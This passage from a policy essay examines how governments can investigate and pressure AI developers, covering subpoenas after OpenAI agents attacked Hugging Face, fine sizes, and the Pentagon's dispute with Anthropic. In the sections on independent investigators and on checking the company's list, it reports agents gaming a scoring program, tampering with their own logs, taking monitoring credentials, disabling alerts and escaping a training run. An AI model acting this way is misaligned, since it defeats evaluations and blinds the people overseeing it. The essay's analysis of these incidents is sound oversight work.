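| Request under the EU's AI Act | The European Commission | Documents, and access to a model to test it | The Act may not cover a prototype that never goes on sale |
| Letter from legislators | Any member of a legislature | Whatever the company chooses to answer | Nobody has to answer without a subpoena |

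Delaware may be in the best position to learn what the directors did. Baker reported on 2 November that the state's Department of Justice, which had approved OpenAI's restructuring a year earlier, has served the company with an investigative subpoena. Delaware supervises the Foundation as a charity, and charity law largely governs how directors behave, so the state can properly ask for the minutes of every committee meeting since May. California, by contrast, could win its case by proving that OpenAI misled the public or created a danger, without establishing which director knew what.

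Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the FTC is investigating OpenAI and other developers. The FTC could send each of them the same definition of a loss of control and demand a count of the incidents that meet it. Officials would then know whether 80 is unusually many, and asking every developer would also answer OpenAI's complaint about being singled out. The exclusion for charities might let the Foundation argue that the FTC cannot bring a case against it, but the FTC could still demand documents from it as a witness.

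Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach* reports that members of a US Senate subcommittee have also written to Sam Altman with questions. A committee can follow up a letter with a subpoena, and senators can question an executive in public, but they are less suited to reading thousands of technical records.

The European Commission can fine a company that responds to a request under the AI Act with incomplete or misleading information. However, the Act's rules for general-purpose models generally exclude models that a company uses only for research before putting them on the market. OpenAI attributes most of the Hugging Face attack to its internal prototype. The Commission could clearly ask about GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part, but OpenAI might contest questions about the prototype.

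American law also protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers, and some of the work that experts do for those lawyers. OpenAI writes that it retained outside experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to assist its lawyers, so it could argue that their reports are protected. Courts don't always accept this argument. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, because the bank would have needed such a report even without a lawsuit. The protection doesn't cover the facts themselves, so an engineer who saw an alert on 27 June can't refuse to describe it on the grounds that she later told a lawyer about it.

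A foreign government that does not know about an incident cannot use any of these powers. California alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, and it mentions foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information. A government may find a strange visitor in a website's records but be unable to tell whose agent it was. American agencies had the same difficulty. According to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, OpenAI disclosed in September that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Census Bureau. In each such case, the government concerned needs to know when OpenAI discovered the access and when it told the agency. A long delay gives citizens less chance to protect themselves if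 their data has leaked, and gives the company time to settle on its version of events before anyone can question it.

### Facts about models and facts about people

Independent investigators have revealed more than anyone else about why the agents attacked. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' step-by-step reasoning, and arranged conversations with staff. Hugging Face had concluded that the agents attacked to get the answers to the hacking test, and OpenAI's report gives a similar explanation. But METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce the answers without solving the problems, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring program worked so that they could make it accept those answers.

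OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That excluded the team that saw the warning signs in May, the 27 June decision to let the tests continue, and the decision to restart cyber tests after the 5 July alarm. METR and Redwood analyse the agents' choices over 91 pages, but the public has to rely on OpenAI's account of the staff's choices. A government that commissions a similar investigation should have it cover events from the first warning onward and let the investigators interview whoever received that warning.

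The victim's records are valuable because the developer cannot edit them. IBTimes UK reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the intruder between 9 and 13 July. These records describe the agents' behaviour in detail but do not show who at OpenAI could have stopped them.

Government testing institutes also learn mostly about models. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024 and reported on its skills in hacking, biology and software. Such tests can show that a model is dangerous before anyone is hurt, but not who read the results or approved the release. The institutes have usually depended on developers for access, and they might never have seen the prototype behind the Hugging Face attack, since OpenAI did not intend to release it.

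Whistleblowers can reveal much of what the testers miss. An engineer who argued that the tests should stop knows who disagreed and what reason they gave. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, gave the SEC and Congress thousands of pages of internal documents, including unpublished company research on harm to teenagers. But an insider may see only one team's work or have a grievance that biases her account, so officials should use her evidence to decide which documents to demand.

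Officials can also discourage insiders from coming forward. In its subpoena, Alabama asks OpenAI for the name of everyone there who raised a safety concern, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. Three weeks earlier, Alabama had joined 14 other states in a letter asking OpenAI not to punish protected whistleblowing. The names would let the state interview witnesses whom the company had not selected, but somebody at OpenAI has to compile the list, which could show managers exactly who complained. It would be safer to ask for the concerns without the names and invite staff to contact the state directly. California already asks anyone with information about the case to come forward.

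Officials can learn from a prospectus, before anything goes wrong, who generally has the power to make a company's decisions. Anthropic's prospectus revealed the founders' 50.1% and the powers of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which no test of its models could have shown. Lyn (2026) reports in *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general* that OpenAI filed its own prospectus confidentially in June 2026. SEC staff can therefore read a draft that the public may not see until shortly before OpenAI sells its shares. A regulator trying to prevent another break-in needs to know who decided to continue a particular test, but even the final prospectus is unlikely to name those people, since investors seldom need that information.

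### Checking the company's list

The disagreement over how much governments can learn would narrow if one of them compared its own list of incidents with a developer's internal log. Officials would first build their list without the developer's help, from victims, internet hosting companies and whistleblowers. Suppose they find 20 incidents, and OpenAI's log contains 88. If 16 of the officials' 20 are also in the log, the log seems to capture about 80% of incidents, and the true total is about

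20 × 88 ÷ 16 = 110.

Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark some fish, release them and see how many of the next catch have marks. The method works well only if being on one list does not make an incident more likely to be on the other. Large incidents are easier for both outsiders and the company to notice, so a result of 80% would probably overstate how complete the log is. A result of 40% would still be damning, because it would mean that the company was hiding incidents or, perhaps worse, had never noticed them.

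Agents may also have altered the log. METR and Redwood found that the agents put much effort into tampering with the records of their own actions. Axios reported that, during the same weeks, agents obtained credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. According to Bonta, OpenAI later reported that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Officials should therefore ask developers to copy each record, as it is made, to a system that the agents cannot reach.

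Even a complete list of incidents would not show who made the decisions. To test whether a government can find that out, officials could pick ten incidents at random and ask who noticed each one first, who could have stopped the activity, who chose to let it continue and when a director heard about it. They would then compare the answers with internal messages from the time. One of the ten might be the training run of 20 September. According to the complaint, OpenAI detected an escaped agent within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours. If the company could document its answers for nine of the ten incidents, auditors and licensing officials would have something to enforce. If it could do so for only three, the government would first have to make the company record who decides, because even a complete answer to a subpoena would not identify the people responsible.

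## Who has leverage over whom

To prevent another dangerous release, a government needs leverage over the people in charge, even if it knows exactly who approved the last one. Fines are the usual threat, and their strength is fairly easy to calculate.

### When a fine is large enough

A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if

*p* × *F* > *G*,

where *p* is the chance that officials detect and prove a breach, *F* is the penalty, and *G* is what the company gains from the breach. The economist Gary Becker made this reasoning famous in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Suppose a developer could earn an extra $300 million by skipping a month of promised tests, and officials catch half of such breaches. The penalty would then have to exceed $600 million. Directors may also obey because they respect the law or dread a scandal, so a smaller penalty sometimes works, but a government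 can't count on that from every board.

Limited liability caps *F*, because a court cannot collect more than the company owns. The cap hardly matters for an ordinary breach, since a large developer could pay $600 million many times over, but it does matter after a catastrophe that does more harm than the company is worth. Investors recently valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, but most of that value would disappear after such a disaster. The $131 billion in cash that Mowshowitz found in its October filing is a better guide to what victims could collect, though suppliers would also have claims on it.

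In all the laws below, the legal maximum is far below the company's assets. The last column uses Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026, which Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* gives as $16.96 billion, or about $184 million a day.

| Law | Maximum penalty | How long Anthropic took to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | 3% of the preceding year's worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is more | About 18 hours |
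| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | About 8 minutes |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | About 8 to 23 minutes |
| California's unfair-competition law | $2,500 per violation | About a second |

Despite its revenue, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter. The times show how small the fines are relative to the business, but not how much a company would earn from a breach.

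California's unfair-competition law has the smallest maximum penalty in the table but could produce the largest total, because the maximum applies to each violation and a court decides how to count them. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that the state is using this law against OpenAI. If a judge counted each of the 80 or so incidents that OpenAI allegedly admitted as one violation, the maximum would be about $200,000. If the judge instead counted each Californian user the company had misled, and there were 10 million of them, the maximum would be $25 billion. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties under this law and a related one on advertising, at $1,250 for each misleading communication about pelvic mesh implants.

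### Why the European fine is so small

A maximum fine of 3% of a past year's revenue equals about 11 days' revenue for a company of stable size, but much less for one that is growing quickly. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.59 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*, so the maximum fine based on that year would be $138 million. By the third quarter of 2026, its revenue had reached a yearly rate of $68 billion, nearly 15 times as much, and the same fine would be about 0.2% of that.

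The Commission could raise the maximum fine by waiting. EU competition law uses revenue from the year before the decision, and if the AI Act works the same way, a fine in 2027 would depend on revenue in 2026. Anthropic's revenue was $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's total will be about $50 billion and the maximum fine about $1.5 billion. But waiting a year to punish a breach would itself weaken the threat, and a company that expects to keep growing will take it even less seriously. Lawmakers could remove the reason to wait by basing the fine on the latest quarter's revenue, multiplied by four.

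An order to stop selling a model can cost a developer far more than a fine. If a model brings in a quarter of Anthropic's revenue and a court halts its sale for 30 days, the company loses up to $1.4 billion in sales, ten times the maximum European fine on 2025 revenue. A 30-day delay to a new model that would have raised revenue by a tenth costs about $550 million. Losses could be smaller, because some customers would use the company's older models, or larger, because others might move to a rival and stay there.

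An order to halt a model also stops the danger, whereas a company can pay a fine and carry on. This is a good reason to give a court or regulator the power to issue one, even if it seldom does.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon threatened Anthropic with something much worse than a fine, and the company still refused its demand.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. In July 2025 the company won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to help the military adopt AI. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Anthropic's usage policy for this work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and even offensive hacking, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare,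 in which weapons attack without a human decision. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security problem at the time, and one of its agencies gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon planned to put Claude on its own AI platform, GenAI.mil, and told Anthropic to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal weapons and surveillance. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include a similar clause.

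Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th. If Anthropic refused, he would either label it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the government and its contractors, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei replied publicly on the 26th that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then banned companies that do business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The Pentagon made the formal designations on 3 March. Its chief negotiator, Emil Michael, had written the memo justifying the label. On 4 March he emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "we are very close here."

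OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. By OpenAI's account, the contract allows all lawful uses but rules out domestic mass surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, largely by referring to existing laws and policies. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called the agreed safeguards "safety theater", though he had an obvious interest in thinking so. OpenAI published only excerpts of the contract, and outsiders would need the full text to judge whether it accepted weaker limits than Anthropic had asked for.

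### Two courts and two laws

The Pentagon had used two separate laws to designate Anthropic, so Anthropic sued in two courts. They reached opposite results.

| | California | Washington, DC |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on buying sensitive military systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can be a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
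| Ruling | Judge Rita Lin struck the designation down on 27 August | The appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September |
| Free speech | The government was punishing public criticism | The contract dispute caused the exclusion |
| Effect | The government may not enforce the wider bans | The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work for it |

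The Washington majority accepted that Anthropic might have good intentions. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that a company "manipulates" a model by training it to refuse certain tasks, whatever the company's motive. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the word should cover only hostile or deceptive acts, like the sabotage listed beside it. Otherwise, she warned, the government could designate any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction it disliked.

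During the litigation, the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude in the middle of a military operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the Washington court instead relied on Anthropic's control over training and its theoretical ability to send updates. Lin had found no evidence that the company could alter a model after delivery.

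On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case over the Pentagon's supply chain risk label. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the same court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). For now, Anthropic is excluded from work for the Pentagon but not for the rest of the government (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

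### The best case for each side

The Pentagon's best argument is that officials should control the use of force because they answer to the president and the public for how the country fights, and a supplier's executives don't. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the Pentagon in court, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier able to withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even if it never intends sabotage. Michael testified that Anthropic's leaders had suggested the military could call them for permission to exceed a limit, an arrangement no commander would want to depend on during an attack.

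The day after Anthropic's stock market debut, Michael added that military suppliers build weapons, so a model they cannot use for "weapons development" is a risk to them. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduces his remarks. His description of the restrictions is broader than the two limits still in dispute in February, which concerned autonomous weapons and surveillance.

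Anthropic can reply that a manufacturer should be free to refuse a use in which it expects its product to fail, especially if the buyer can go elsewhere. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reports that the Pentagon's spokesman said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If that is right, Anthropic's limits would have restricted the military very little.

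The Pentagon was entitled to stop buying Claude, and Lin agreed that it could choose its own suppliers. It had much less justification for forbidding its contractors to deal with Anthropic on unrelated civilian work. Hegseth's two threats also contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential to national security.

The threat of designation can also weaken safety. Seventeen former national security officials told the Washington court that no developer can keep its safety promises if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. A board that watched this dispute might write fewer limits into its next contract.

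### What the threat was worth

The $200 million agreement was worth little more than one day of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so the Pentagon had little leverage as a customer. The label was much more serious. Anthropic estimated that the full set of bans would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", a loss more than ten times the maximum European fine. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns.

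Even this did not change Anthropic's decision. But the threat was never fully carried out, because Lin suspended the wider bans on 26 March, less than a month after they began. The Pentagon's own exclusion stayed in force because in April the Washington court refused to suspend it. Anthropic then grew quickly enough to replace the lost business many times over. The dispute is therefore not evidence of how the company would have behaved if every defence contractor had left.

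Being privately held may also have helped Anthropic to resist. In February it had no publicly traded shares whose price could fall, and a listed company's board might have given in by the deadline. The founders' 50.1% of the general vote played no part, because they have held it only since the listing in November.

### What a purchase contract can do

Governments can use purchase contracts to obtain promises that no statute requires. A contract can require a developer to give notice before replacing a model, keep the old model available during the changeover, report security failures, and let officials test each new model. In return, the government can promise to pay and to respect limits on how it uses the models.

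Anthropic's limits were hard to enforce because it could not see how the military used Claude or switch off the model after delivery. If an officer had used Claude to search the messages of millions of Americans, Anthropic might never have found out. Auditors can have the same difficulty when they examine a developer. An inspector general, an official who investigates a department from within, could check whether the military kept to such limits and report breaches to both sides without revealing secret operations.

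The remedies also favor the government. American government contracts normally let the government end them at any time if it pays for completed work and some of the costs of stopping. The company usually cannot recover the profits it expected from the rest of the contract. If the government breaks a limit on use, the company can sue for money or refuse to supply the next model, but a court is unlikely to order soldiers to stop using the current one. A company that fails to deliver can lose the contract and, as Anthropic's case shows, possibly much other business.

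If a contract permits "all lawful uses", legislators and the lawyers who interpret the law for the government decide the limits. A clause that forbids a named use still applies if Congress later makes that use legal, which is the strongest reason for a developer to insist on naming the use and for a government to resist. OpenAI's reliance on existing laws could come close to a named limit if its contract fixes those laws as they stood at signing. Otherwise, a change in the law could loosen the limit.

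Purchase contracts are a weak way to govern a board, because they mostly cover the product the government buys. An agency could in theory buy only from developers whose safety committees can halt a release, but agencies that urgently want a model are the most tempted to waive that condition. In this dispute, the buyer was asking for fewer restrictions.

### How much the state needs the developers

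Freedom Bunker repeats a CNBC report that the American military kept using Anthropic's Claude models to support operations in the war with Iran even after the talks had collapsed. Trump's order gave the Pentagon six months to replace them. The military would not have needed that long if Claude had been easy to replace.

The Pentagon's dependence on Anthropic was temporary. By 11 September, the Pentagon was ready to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Hegseth had told Amodei that other suppliers raised no such objections. A developer therefore has less leverage over a government when its rivals will accept terms it refuses. If OpenAI and Google had insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, force the companies to supply it, or use weaker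 models. Employees of both companies filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but in a personal capacity (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

A company has more leverage over the government when it alone has a capability the government wants. Anthropic's Mythos model is unusually good at finding flaws in software, and by April the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun to use it, although the president had told all agencies to stop using the company's products. Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment". The government thus made an exception where it had no ready substitute, and a developer that stayed ahead in several fields at once could expect more exceptions.

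Governments also need the industry's money. The Los Angeles Times reports that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that this funding helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. That gives state officials a reason to avoid upsetting either company. Yet California's attorney general sued OpenAI. Voters elect him separately from the governor, so he does not have to balance the budget. Giving enforcement to such an official may be one way to protect it from this kind of pressure.

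### Threats to leave

A developer can threaten to take its jobs and taxes elsewhere. Sam Altman said in May 2023 that OpenAI might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, then said within days that it had no plans to leave. Meta carried out a narrower threat in 2024, when it declined to release in the EU a new model that could process images and blamed unpredictable regulation.

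Most of these laws apply wherever a company is incorporated, so a company that moved its headquarters would also have to give up its customers in the jurisdiction to escape them. A threat to leave is therefore believable for a single product in a small market, but hardly for the whole of California or Europe.

A developer's threat to move elsewhere is stronger when it has yet to choose where to build a data centre, and is more likely to sway a governor worried about jobs than a prosecutor pursuing a case. Governments can weaken the threat by adopting similar rules. California and New York have largely done this, so a developer would gain very little by moving from one to the other.

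### The argument from China

Developers often warn that strict rules would let Chinese companies overtake them. A government that slowed only its own developers could end up with less influence over the most capable models, but this risk is much greater with some rules than with others. Recording who approved a release takes a few hours, while pausing training for a year might give up the lead altogether. Lawmakers should compare the delay a rule would cause with the developer's lead, since a 21-day test, for example, would use up little of a six-month lead.

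The same rivalry can justify stricter rules. If a model could decide a contest between states, letting a spy copy its weights would be a disaster, so the government has good reason to demand better security from the company that owns it.

Both sides of the Pentagon dispute could cite competition with China. The government wanted unrestricted use of the best tools, and the former officials who supported Anthropic argued that excluding the company would deprive the country of advanced AI during that competition. Because the argument supports both sides, it can't settle the dispute without estimates of how much each outcome would affect the competition.

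Export controls also give the state leverage over developers. American companies owe part of their lead to these controls, which have restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022. If a developer asks the government to maintain them, the government could ask for audits or stop authority in return.

### Investors, suppliers and staff

Investors and other outsiders also have power over a board, and they can act faster than governments. Anthropic's investors have little voting power over the company because the founders' share outweighs theirs. They can still refuse to put in more money, but Anthropic has $131 billion in cash and can wait. The threat is more serious for a developer that needs new funding soon, as OpenAI did while negotiating its restructuring in 2025.

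Suppliers of computing power have more leverage. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, almost all of it for computing and infrastructure, which equals about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka devi halka arz öncesi güncel finansal tablolarını açıkladı*, a Turkish summary of a CNBC report, adds that most of the company's capacity comes from Amazon, Google and SpaceX. Google and SpaceX also own competing developers. Either could demand better terms when a contract expires or delay supplying more machines, even though neither can vote for a director at Anthropic.

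These commitments put pressure on the board even when no supplier makes a threat. The growth in Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expenses implies that they came to about $19 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or $69 million a day. If the company stopped selling its models for 30 days and still had to pay for all its machines, the bill would be about $2 billion. It could use some of the machines for other work, such as safety research, but that would not bring in revenue. Long contracts for computing power make every later pause more expensive, so a safety committee should review them before the company signs.

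Suppliers also depend on their customers. SpaceX would have trouble replacing a tenant that pays it $1.25 billion a month. A government that lacks leverage over a developer may have plenty over the developer's suppliers, which need permits, electricity and export licences. The government could make the sale of computing power for the largest training runs conditional on an audit. Only a few companies can supply that much, so it would have fewer firms to watch.

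OpenAI's staff forced its board to take back Altman in November 2023 by threatening to leave together. They could do this because the company could not easily replace them, and that may be changing. Financial Express reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees and earned more than $6.6 million for each of them over the preceding year. The few people who direct the most important research may still be irreplaceable, but as models do more of the work, a threat by several hundred engineers to resign will worry a board less. Governments that rely on employees to resist or report reckless decisions should give them legal protection while they still have this power.

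Staff who hold shares may also press for a release that they would oppose if they had only a salary.

### Finding out who would give way

Officials could measure part of a developer's incentive to disobey an order delaying a release. Before a major release, managers usually forecast how much it will earn. A regulator with the right to see that forecast could work out what a 30-day delay would cost the developer and compare it with the largest fine the law allows. If the delay would cost $500 million and the fine could not exceed $1 million, obedience would have to depend on something else, such as the threat of an injunction or the directors' own principles.

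The Pentagon dispute may yield better evidence once the litigation ends. If the full court upholds the exclusion, researchers could compare developers' military contracts from before and after the ruling. Fewer explicit limits in the later contracts would suggest that the threat of exclusion had influenced companies the government never punished. If Anthropic drops its two limits when a large group of customers is about to leave, that would show roughly how much business it must stand to lose before it changes its decision.

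California's case against OpenAI could test how much leverage the state has over a developer. If the state won an order for stricter test environments, OpenAI could comply, move the tests elsewhere, or persuade politicians to weaken the law. An order that delayed a valuable model by several months would be the most informative result. If OpenAI obeyed it and stayed in California, threats by any developer to leave the state would be much less credible.
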